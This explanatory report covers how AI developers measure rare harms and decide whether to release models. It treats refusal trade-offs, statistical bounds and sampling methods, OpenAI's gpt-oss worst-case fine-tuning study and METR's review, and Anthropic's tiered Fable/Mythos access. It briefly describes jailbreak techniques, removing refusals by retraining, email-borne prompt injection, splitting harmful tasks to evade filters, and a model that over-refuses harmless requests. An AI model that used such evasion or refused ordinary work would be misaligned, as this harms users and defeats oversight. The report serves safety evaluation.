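A model has a 50% chance of passing a prompt when its ability equals the prompt's difficulty. The researchers set the average ability of the reference models to zero, so a model of average ability passes a prompt of difficulty zero half the time. Testing a new model starts with the existing prompts. If they are too easy or too hard for it, a search program combines plain requests with changes that make them harder until it finds prompts the new model passes about half the time.

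Separate scales for harmful and harmless requests show the trade-off between refusing the former and answering the latter. Of five new models that the researchers tested, Falcon-H1R-7B was the best at refusing harmful requests and the worst at answering harmless ones. Its estimated ability was about 3.3 on the harmful scale and −2.2 on the harmless one. On prompts of difficulty zero, the formula implies that it would refuse 96% of the harmful requests but answer only 10% of the harmless ones. A test that used only attacks would have ranked it as the safest of the five.

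Wang and colleagues tried the method only on openly available models, most of them fairly small, and used other AI models to judge many of the answers. They also made the harmful prompts harder with a catalogue of known attack techniques, so a developer could overfit to these prompts as well.

The scale doesn't include how often people send each kind of request or how much damage a bad answer would do, so it isn't enough to estimate expected harm. A 50% boundary is also too lenient for severe harms. A model that refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time is well above that boundary, but someone who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting an answer if the attempts are independent. A developer could use the formula to estimate where refusals drop below 99.9%, but it doesn't fit every model well enough. The search picked harmful requests that one reference model refused about half the time,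 but the formula predicted that the model would refuse them 83% of the time.

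## What can a test set say about harms too rare to appear in it?

A few hundred prompts are enough to check that a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests. For the worst harms, a developer would like to know whether the model fails once in a million requests, but few test sets are close to that large, so tests for these harms usually find no failures. The remaining risk, from failures too rare to expect in a test of ordinary size, is called tail risk.

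### What a clean result rules out

If a model does harm in a share p of trials, its chance of getting through one trial without harm is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the chances multiply:

**chance of a clean result in n trials = (1 − p)^n**

Kaur applies this to AdvBench's 520 prompts. A model with a true harm rate of 1% would produce no harmful output on the test only 0.5% of the time. A model with a rate of 0.1% would produce none 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01% would produce none 95% of the time.

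An assessor with a clean result wants to reason in the other direction, from the result to the rate. The standard approach is to find the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, and to rule out anything higher. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n**

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. For 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a rate of 0.1% is well below that, so it can easily pass.

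Even if the 520 trials had been a random sample of the hypothetical service's 100 million daily conversations, finding no harmful outcomes in them would still have been consistent with up to 570,000 a day, about 41 times as many as the service really has.

A developer needs 2,995 trials with no harmful outcome to get the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate below 0.1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives this figure for false alarms by detectors of AI-written text. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is over many repeated tests, not the probability that this particular model's rate is below the bound.

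The developer also has to choose the number of trials in advance. If it tests up to three fresh sets of 520 prompts and reports only a clean result, a model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 93% chance of producing at least one clean set.

The bound also depends on someone noticing every harm. Williams and colleagues had a dataset of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, for which the rule of three would give a bound of about 0.0004%. But they estimated that their automated audit could detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 0.003%, seven times as high.

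### How far should one result change a developer's mind?

An upper bound gives a range of possible rates, but it doesn't tell a developer how much more confident to be after a clean test. Kaur answers this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. One is that the model has an elevated harm rate. The other is that it has an acceptable rate, which Kaur sets at half the elevated one because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. For a clean result:

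**likelihood ratio = [(1 − elevated rate) ÷ (1 − acceptable rate)]^n**

The developer multiplies this number by its odds that the risk is elevated. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. A developer who began with a probability of 50% would end at 44%, which is a small change.

If exactly one of the 520 prompts produces harm, the ratio is about 1.54, and the same developer would raise their probability of elevated risk from 50% to 61%. The table uses Kaur's formulas to show this probability after each result, starting from 50%.

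| Elevated rate | Acceptable rate | After no failures in 520 | After exactly one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 37% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

A test with no failures is strong evidence that the risk of a common harm is not elevated, but almost no evidence when the harm is rare. A single failure on a rare harm still roughly doubles the odds that the risk is elevated.

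Kaur calculates that a clean result and a single failure carry equal weight when the elevated rate is about 0.13%, and that above this rate the clean result is the stronger evidence. At 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. Both results favour the acceptable rate in that case, because a model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts. A clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

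These comparisons are about how often a model fails, which is a separate question from whether it can produce a harmful output at all. One failure that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that it can. If the testers' procedure has a 1% chance of falsely reporting such a failure, a reproduced failure multiplies by 100 the odds that the model has the ability. A benchmark run with no failures barely changes those odds, because a model that produces harmful outputs very rarely will usually pass too.

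### How the cost of a mistake sets the size of the test

Kaur works out how much evidence a developer needs from the cost of being wrong. The developer should release the model only if:

**probability of elevated risk × cost of a wrong release ≤ probability of acceptable risk × cost of an unnecessary delay**

If a wrong release would cost 100 times as much as an unnecessary delay, and the developer starts from even odds, the test has to reduce the odds of elevated risk to one in 100. The number of clean trials this takes is approximately:

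**trials needed = ln(100) ÷ (elevated rate − acceptable rate)**

Since ln(100) is about 4.6, an elevated rate of 1% requires 915 prompts, 0.1% requires 9,204, and 0.01% (one in 10,000) requires 92,097.

The number of prompts needed depends less on how bad a mistake would be than on how rare the harm is. If a wrong release were 1,000 times as bad as a delay, the developer would need about 138,000 prompts at the one-in-10,000 rate, about 50% more. If instead the harm were ten times rarer, the developer would need about 921,000.

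Even with 92,097 prompts, requiring a clean result would be a poor way to compare such similar rates. A model with the acceptable rate of one in 20,000 would produce four or five harmful outputs on average and have only about a 1% chance of producing none, so the developer would reject nearly every acceptable model. It would do better to count failures. In 300,000 prompts, an acceptable model would typically fail 15 times and one with the elevated rate 30 times, and a result of 15 would give the hundredfold shift. Alternatively, the developer could set a much lower acceptable rate, such as one in a million. About 46,500 clean prompts would then be enough, and an acceptable model would pass 95% of the time.

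Kaur assumes a practical limit of 100,000 prompts and concludes that clean benchmarks can't provide this much evidence about harms as rare as one in 100,000. Automated replays of real conversations already exceed that limit. The limit is more realistic for hostile prompts, which have to be different enough to count as separate trials.

### What counts as one trial?

Test writers often produce prompts by filling in templates or rewording a few originals. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next, so 25 versions of a request provide much less evidence than 25 unrelated requests. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with a simple formula:

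**effective number of trials = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]**

Here m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, they would provide as much information as about 153 independent prompts, and the upper bound after a clean result would rise from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modeling the clustering statistically for formal reports.

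Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same difficulty. In its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic said that four of 328 hostile prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but it counted prompts rather than responses. The rate per prompt was 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response could have been from about 0.2%, if each of the four prompts drew one harmful response, to 1.2%, if each drew five. Users receive responses, so the rate per response was the more useful figure, but readers couldn't calculate it.

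Counting smaller units can also make a bound look tighter than it should. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a check of an automated evaluator for false signals, which found none in 20 components and so gives an upper bound of 13.9% on their rate. Counting the components separately under each set of operating conditions turns the same result into 0 out of 54, with a bound of 5.4%. The paper sensibly bases its safety claim on the 20 components.

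In red-teaming, an independent trial is usually a whole campaign. If an expert sends a model 100 messages, adapting each one to the previous reply, Kaur counts that as one trial. If the expert fails, that one trial rules out only campaign success rates above 95%. The messages aren't independent, so they don't support the upper bound of about 3% per message that 100 independent failures would give. To get another trial, someone else has to start again without knowing what the first expert learned.

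A single campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts if it reliably separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to lower the odds as much, if dangerous models respond harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones to 0.05%.

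Suppose instead that the campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones. A failure then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by only 1.5, and a success raises them by only 6%. Five failures of this campaign provide less evidence than one failure of a campaign that separates dangerous models from acceptable ones well. Both kinds of campaign succeed against 90% of dangerous models, so a reader who sees only that rate can't tell which kind the developer ran.

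To find out, the developer has to run the same campaign against reference models, including one it knows is dangerous. An acceptable reference model is harder to find, because the developer needs good evidence that it is acceptable. If the new model behaves better because it recognises the test, and the reference model doesn't recognise it, a failed campaign is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

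### Testing rare uses more often than they occur

A developer can test dangerous kinds of use more often than they occur in practice and correct for this afterwards, as long as it knows how common each kind is.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses an old study of IBM software to show why failure frequencies matter so much. About a third of the software's faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

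In stratified sampling, the developer divides use into classes, tests each class separately and weights each result by that class's share of real use. The table shows what a developer might find from 10,000 test conversations on the hypothetical service.

| Class of use | Share of real use | Conversations tested | Harmful outcomes found | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
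| Foreseeable misuse | 0.99% | 3,000 | 30 | 0.0099% |
| Determined attack | 0.01% | 2,000 | 600 | 0.0030% |
| All use | 100% | 10,000 | 630 | 0.0129% |

The raw failure rate in the test is 6.3%, but the weighted estimate is 0.0129%, close to the true rate of 0.0139%.

The estimate is less precise than it looks, because a test that found no harm in ordinary use is still consistent with a harm rate of up to 0.06% there. Since ordinary use makes up nearly all conversations, a rate that high could raise the overall rate to more than 0.07%. If the developer mainly cares about the overall rate, it should test more ordinary conversations.

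If the developer cares about harm weighted by severity, testing many attacks is the better choice. It can then estimate the harm from attacks at about 300,000 units a day, give or take 20,000, while ordinary use could add at most about 59,000. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about one attack, and the developer would estimate the harm from attacks at either zero or a million units a day, depending on whether that attack succeeded.

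The developer can also use software to find the inputs most likely to cause failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that when models solve variations on school maths problems, a small set of inputs causes a disproportionate share of the failures. The researchers trained a sampling program to draw those inputs more often, then corrected for the oversampling. They estimated error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate itself. But conversations with the public lack the clear right answers and known range of variations that maths problems have.

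### Borrowing failures from an unsafe model

Some rare failures depend on chance. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request 9,999 times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing its most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it chose words partly at random, as usual, and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

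Ten thousand answers per request is expensive, so the researchers used importance sampling. They made a deliberately unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity, collected answers from that version, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

**weight = probability of the answer from the original model ÷ probability of the same answer from the unsafe version**

The sum of the weights, divided by the number of answers sampled, estimates how often the original model would do harm. In the invented case below, a model can give only three answers to a request.

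| Answer | Original model | Unsafe version | Expected number in 1,000 samples from the unsafe version | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.97% | 60% | 600 | Not counted | 0 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.02% | 30% | 300 | 1/1,500 | 0.2 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.01% | 10% | 100 | 1/1,000 | 0.1 |

The total weight is 0.3, and dividing it by 1,000 gives 0.03%, exactly the original model's harm rate. If the developer had sampled 1,000 answers from the original model instead, it would have had a 74% chance of seeing no harm.

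On real models, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results of brute-force sampling. They could estimate harm rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

The method can fail badly if the unsafe version rarely takes one of the original model's routes to harm. Suppose the unsafe version gives answer B only 0.001% of the time. In 99 out of 100 tests, 1,000 samples won't include answer B, and the developer will estimate the rate of harm at about 0.02%, missing a third of it. In the remaining test, answer B will appear with a weight of 10, and the estimate will jump to about 1%, more than 30 times too high. The estimates are right on average, but a developer who runs only one test will get a wrong estimate.

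Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They train the unsafe version to make the harm more common while keeping its routes to harm close to the original model's. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling in the tests where they could best check the answer. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. But those tests used GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, and simple events such as particular words appearing. The researchers also warn that the weights they observe can't prove that the unsafe version covers routes nobody has seen.

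Both methods require access to the model's internals, which outside auditors rarely have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and responses. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if 10% of responses exceed 1,000 words, 10% of those exceed 3,000, and 10% of those exceed 10,000, then 0.1% of all responses exceed 10,000 words. At each stage, the program searches near the prompts whose responses came closest to the rare event.

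Eshra and colleagues used this to estimate how often GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models produce extremely long answers, from as few as 200 responses. But software generated the prompts from a mathematical formula, and the rates changed substantially with a different set of prompts. They therefore present the rates as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

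Precise estimates for individual prompts don't solve this problem either. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request, Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. Even with an accurate measurement of the original wording, a developer who tested nothing else would have badly underestimated the risk.

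### Forecasting from the worst test results

Another approach is to study how close the model came to failing. The pattern of harm probabilities among the riskiest queries in a small test may indicate how risky the worst queries will be in a much larger deployment.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turn this into a forecast. They estimate each test query's chance p of producing a bad output and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century, suggests that the highest scores will often follow a straight line:

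**ln(share of queries with a score above s) = a × s + b**

The method fits the line to the ten highest scores and extends it. The worst score expected among n queries is the score that one in n queries exceeds.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. These chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If this trend continues, the exponent will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 will then have a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

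Evaluators can use the same line to forecast the chance of at least one bad output across all queries. That chance can be high even when no single query is very risky. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad output will produce at least one 63% of the time.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A Claude model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual figure 72% of the time, and the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of more than a factor of 200. It also gave false reassurance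 by underestimating the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

They did better on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would take actions such as seeking power. The forecast of the model's highest chance of choosing the bad option was off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. But these questions are very different from real decisions.

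In most of the misuse tests, the researchers measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of full answers would have taken too much compute. The weighted estimates from Angell and colleagues could replace that shortcut. The largest deployment in the tests was about 1,000 times the size of the test set, whereas a developer who goes from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones has to extrapolate by a factor of a million.

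Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may use it in new settings.

Even when that assumption holds, the test set can be too small to include an important kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tried the method on real prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic, and measured the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven open models. Jones and colleagues may have had better results because, for each topic, one model wrote all the queries from one set of instructions, whereas real users write many kinds of prompts, some very rare.

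Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. The training needs safeguards, because a model can become more predictable by getting worse. In a trial without those safeguards, a model that was supposed to protect a password became easier to forecast, but its highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

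### More of the same use, or a new one?

All of these methods let a developer use thousands of trials to estimate what will happen in millions or billions of similar ones, with errors that range from a few percent to a factor of 50 or more.

Stratified sampling also lets the developer update its estimate when the mix of uses changes. If attacks on the hypothetical service rise from 0.01% to 0.1% of conversations, the developer can put the new share into the table and raise its estimate of the overall rate from about 0.013% to 0.04% without running another test. This works only if attackers still succeed 30% of the time. If they have found a better method, the developer needs new trials to measure its success rate.

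The problem is more serious when the test omits a kind of use entirely. Kaur points out that a model could be harmless on nearly everything in a test set yet harmful on nearly everything people actually ask. Finding no harm in the test then places no upper limit on the harm rate in real use, however many prompts the test contains, unless the developer can justify an assumption that links test results to real use.

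Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no harm, which puts an upper bound of 0.003% on the rate of harm. The developer then lets the chatbot read users' email, and attackers begin to hide instructions in the messages they send. None of the tested conversations included an email, so the developer has run no trials of this attack, and the upper bound on its success rate is 100%.

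## Which framing should govern a decision to release a model?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before knowing everything people will do with it. The developer can estimate the total harm from all expected use, check that a specified attacker can't do more than a set amount of damage, or compare the model with what people can already get elsewhere. The same test results can lead to a different decision under each approach.

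### Minimising expected harm

Under this rule, the developer considers options such as releasing the model, delaying it or restricting who can use it, and picks the one with the lowest expected harm, counting lost benefits as harm. Kaur's comparison of a wrong release with an unnecessary delay is a simple version of this rule.

The rule's main attraction is that it includes the effects on everyone. Suppose that each day a stricter filter would prevent 1,000 units of harm but also block a million ordinary conversations, each worth a hundredth of a unit to the user. A developer that considered only attackers would install the filter, even though the value lost would be ten times the harm prevented.

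But the developer needs to know how many people will attempt an attack, and for the worst harms nobody knows that number. Suppose an attack would kill a million people and has a 1% chance of success. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year if someone tries it once a decade, but 10 a year if someone tries it once in a thousand years. A developer can't tell from usage logs which figure is closer to the truth, so one that wants to release its model can choose the lower figure.

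### Safety against a stated worst case

A worst-case rule avoids that guess. The developer releases the model only if an attacker with stated skill, access and resources could not use it to cause more than a set level of harm. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, argue for this kind of test when anyone will be able to download a model. They point out that developers of earlier open models reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, although a determined attacker can retrain the model before using it.

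The case for the rule is strongest when a single successful attempt at misuse would be catastrophic and the developer can't undo the release, because a developer that wrongly assumed nobody would try couldn't correct the mistake.

The rule gives no weight to benefits, however, and its result depends on the choice of attacker and limit, which the developer usually makes. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, saying the new version would better match the threat it was worried about. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic's August risk report says its models may give relevant threat actors significant help but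 do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but models that might have crossed the old threshold are now below it.

### Comparing a model with what people already have

A marginal-risk rule counts only the harm a release adds. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, a developer that withholds its own prevents very little harm and deprives everyone else of the benefits.

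This comparison doesn't always favour release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applied it to two uses of open models. The paper found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders can use AI too, but a considerable one from sexual images made without consent, against which good defences seemed hard to find. It also says that its framework is not enough for a release decision, because the framework doesn't include a way to weigh the added benefits against the added risk.

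A properly done expected-harm estimate already includes the comparison with what would happen without the release, because harm that would happen anyway is the same under every option. In practice, developers who talk about marginal risk often compare only test scores. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

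The most serious objection is that small increases in risk accumulate, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5%, the total rises by 63%, yet each developer can truthfully say that its own model added little. The rule also lets the least careful company set the standard for the rest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised Microsoft's assessment as "contingent on other companies' risk tolerance" because it takes account of the help already available from other tools, including open models.

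Anthropic allows itself to use marginal risk, with conditions. If it judges that the industry's AI systems pose a high absolute risk, and it justifies going ahead partly by comparison with them, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part, the report needs approval from the chief executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the August report's discussion of both absolute and marginal risk.

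A company in the lead can't make the marginal argument, because nobody else offers anything comparable. Anthropic's policy covers this case too. If Anthropic has a model that dramatically speeds up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

### One model, released four ways

The invented service from the start shows how the rules can lead to different decisions. Determined attackers make 10,000 attempts a day, 30% succeed, and each success counts as 100 units of harm, for a total of 300,000 a day. If the developer published the model's weights, attackers could remove the safeguards, and in the worst case every attempt would succeed. If the developer instead checked users' identities, perhaps only a tenth as many attackers would get in.

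The last column covers the case where a rival's downloadable model already lets the same people succeed 80% of the time and attackers use whichever model works better.

| Release | Attempts a day | Success rate | Weighted harm a day | Worst case per attempt | Harm added to the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service with safeguards | 10,000 | 30% | 300,000 | 30 | 0 |
| Downloadable weights | 10,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 100 | 200,000 |
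| Vetted users, same safeguards | 1,000 | 30% | 30,000 | 30 | 0 |
| Vetted users, no safeguards | 1,000 | 100% | 100,000 | 100 | 20,000 |

Releasing the model to vetted users without safeguards carries a third of the expected harm of releasing it to the public with safeguards. But its worst case is more than three times as bad, because one impostor who passes the check can use the model without safeguards. The public service looks harmless in the marginal comparison, because its attackers would do better with the rival's model. That would change if the rival withdrew its model or people found it too hard to run.

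For catastrophic harm, a developer should first apply the worst-case rule as a limit that no option may exceed, then use expected harm to choose among the remaining options. Marginal risk belongs in the second step. If developers can also use it to justify exceeding the limit, the limit will rise with every release. This order has a drawback when other companies have already exceeded the limit, because a developer that holds back gives up benefits and prevents little harm. Even then, the developer should at least state the absolute risk.

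### Open weights and the gpt-oss study

OpenAI used both a worst-case test and a marginal comparison in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an outsider could make the larger of the two models. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but couldn't build one like it from scratch.

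The researchers trained one version to stop refusing and others to score as high as possible on biology or hacking tests. The first version refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its general abilities. A worst-case assessment of a downloadable model should therefore assume that its refusal training offers almost no protection.

They compared the results with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High level of danger. On OpenAI's four main biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the two models were about equal on average. The retrained model never beat o3 at hacking, and neither could break into the simulated networks without hints. The extra training hardly improved its hacking, mostly because its failures came from general weaknesses,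 such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon.

The researchers made the marginal comparison with three open models from Chinese companies. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests, for example, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. OpenAI had not retrained the other models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities people could already download but did not substantially advance them, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

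The study did not estimate how many people would misuse the model or how much good it would do, so it can't support a claim about expected harm. It also warns that its measurements are noisy. It says developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of modest releases could gradually bring open models to a dangerous level.

### What METR questioned

METR reviewed the study's methods before the release, under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve what METR published. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR counted eight. Some improved the study considerably. For example, OpenAI corrected a biology test that had overestimated performance, and added training data that more closely resembled the test.

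METR's remaining concern was the threshold for rating a model as High. It had urgently asked OpenAI for clear criteria and considered the answer only partial. OpenAI said it had set biology thresholds in advance, but did not share them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. This matters because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. Outsiders can check that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how close o3 was to that threshold.

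The threat model also left out a plausible route to harm. METR notes that it did not cover, for example, a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the result. Someone with no budget could download that version. When people can share modified models, attackers can use ones they lack the skill or money to make, so a worst-case test should assume the resources of the best-equipped group likely to publish its work.

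METR did not judge whether OpenAI should have released the weights. Its review supports the experiments' methods more than the decision to release.

### Open models since gpt-oss

Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also puts the gap at less than a year. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its hosted product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. If the gap is similar in biology, downloadable models will have reached that level by about July 2026. The estimates come from general benchmarks, so the gap in biology could differ, though Wallace and colleagues also wrote that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

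A developer that repeated OpenAI's comparison in December 2026 would therefore measure its model against much stronger competitors. It could release a model far more dangerous than gpt-oss and still report that it had added little risk.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that a comparison made on release day can't determine how much harm will follow, because later training can weaken a model's protections and better reasoning can make misuse more practical. It recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new comparison. A new comparison would help with the next release, but not with weights people have already downloaded.

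*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of open-weight release, so that developers have more choices than publishing everything or nothing. It recommends that government AI safety institutes lead the work on risk thresholds and clearly documented testing methods. That would partly address METR's concern, since people outside the company could see the thresholds.

### Correcting mistakes on a hosted service

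A developer that runs the model on its own servers can change or withdraw it after release. Suppose a new workaround raised the attack success rate on the invented service from 30% to 100%. This would add 700,000 units of harm per day, so a developer that took ten days to find and fix the problem would be responsible for an extra 7 million units. If the weights were downloadable, the success rate would stay at 100% for as long as anyone used the model.

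Developers can correct only the problems they notice. Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default to monitor the safety of Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable public model, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, written about an earlier version, lists the purposes as catching new attacks, catching abuse spread over many requests, and reducing false alarms. A filter that sees one request at a time would miss someone who divides a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. The record has gaps, though, because some business customers can still use Fable 5.2 without any data retention until Anthropic finishes a system that monitors data on the customer's own servers.

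Developers can also loosen safeguards that turn out to be too strict. After releasing Fable 5, Anthropic updated the model's biology filters so they flagged fewer harmless requests. An expected-harm rule suits such decisions because the developer can use real traffic to estimate what each version of a filter blocks.

As a last resort, the developer can withdraw the whole model. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access on 12 June, after an export-control directive from the US government. Anthropic later restored the model. The suspension is evidence that a company can cut off a hosted model within days of its release, but it also interrupted every legitimate user's work.

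The advantages of hosting don't help much if the first successful attack is catastrophic. Hosting therefore justifies an expected-harm rule only for harms whose first instances are tolerable and visible in the logs. For the most severe harms, the developer still needs to meet a worst-case limit before release.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic combines public and vetted access. In November 2026, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those fields.

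When Fable's filters flag a request, most Claude applications pass it to a less capable model instead of refusing. Anthropic sends cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. A student with an innocent question about viruses still gets an answer, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the request were refused, and Anthropic can make the filters stricter. On one scientific research test, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, which suggests that the safeguards do little damage to that kind of work.

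The same model can thus warrant two different release decisions, because the users and safeguards differ. On the hypothetical service, removing the safeguards raises the success rate of attacks from 30% to 100%, so vetting must keep out more than 70% of attack attempts for the unprotected version to do less total harm than the public one. This threshold holds only if the remaining attackers are no more dangerous than average, and those who can pass an identity check or steal a vetted user's account are probably more skilled than those who can't.

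For Mythos, the worst-case attacker should therefore be someone inside an approved organisation, or someone who has taken over its account. For Fable, it should be a skilled member of the public trying to get past the filters. A developer that tested against only one of these attackers would learn little about the other release.

Vetted access can also give a developer time to build safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first let only a handful of organisations use a Mythos-level model, because it considered existing safeguards insufficient. Less than three months later, Anthropic released a public version with new safeguards.

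The thresholds behind these decisions are still hard to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card on an exercise in which 13 of 16 participants in one biology scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But graders never gave a report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided the model had not reached its threshold for new weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what result would have reached it, much as METR asked OpenAI about gpt-oss.

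### Use inside the developer's own company

Developers use new models themselves, often before the public can. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased model internally, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5. The company also raised its rating of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low".

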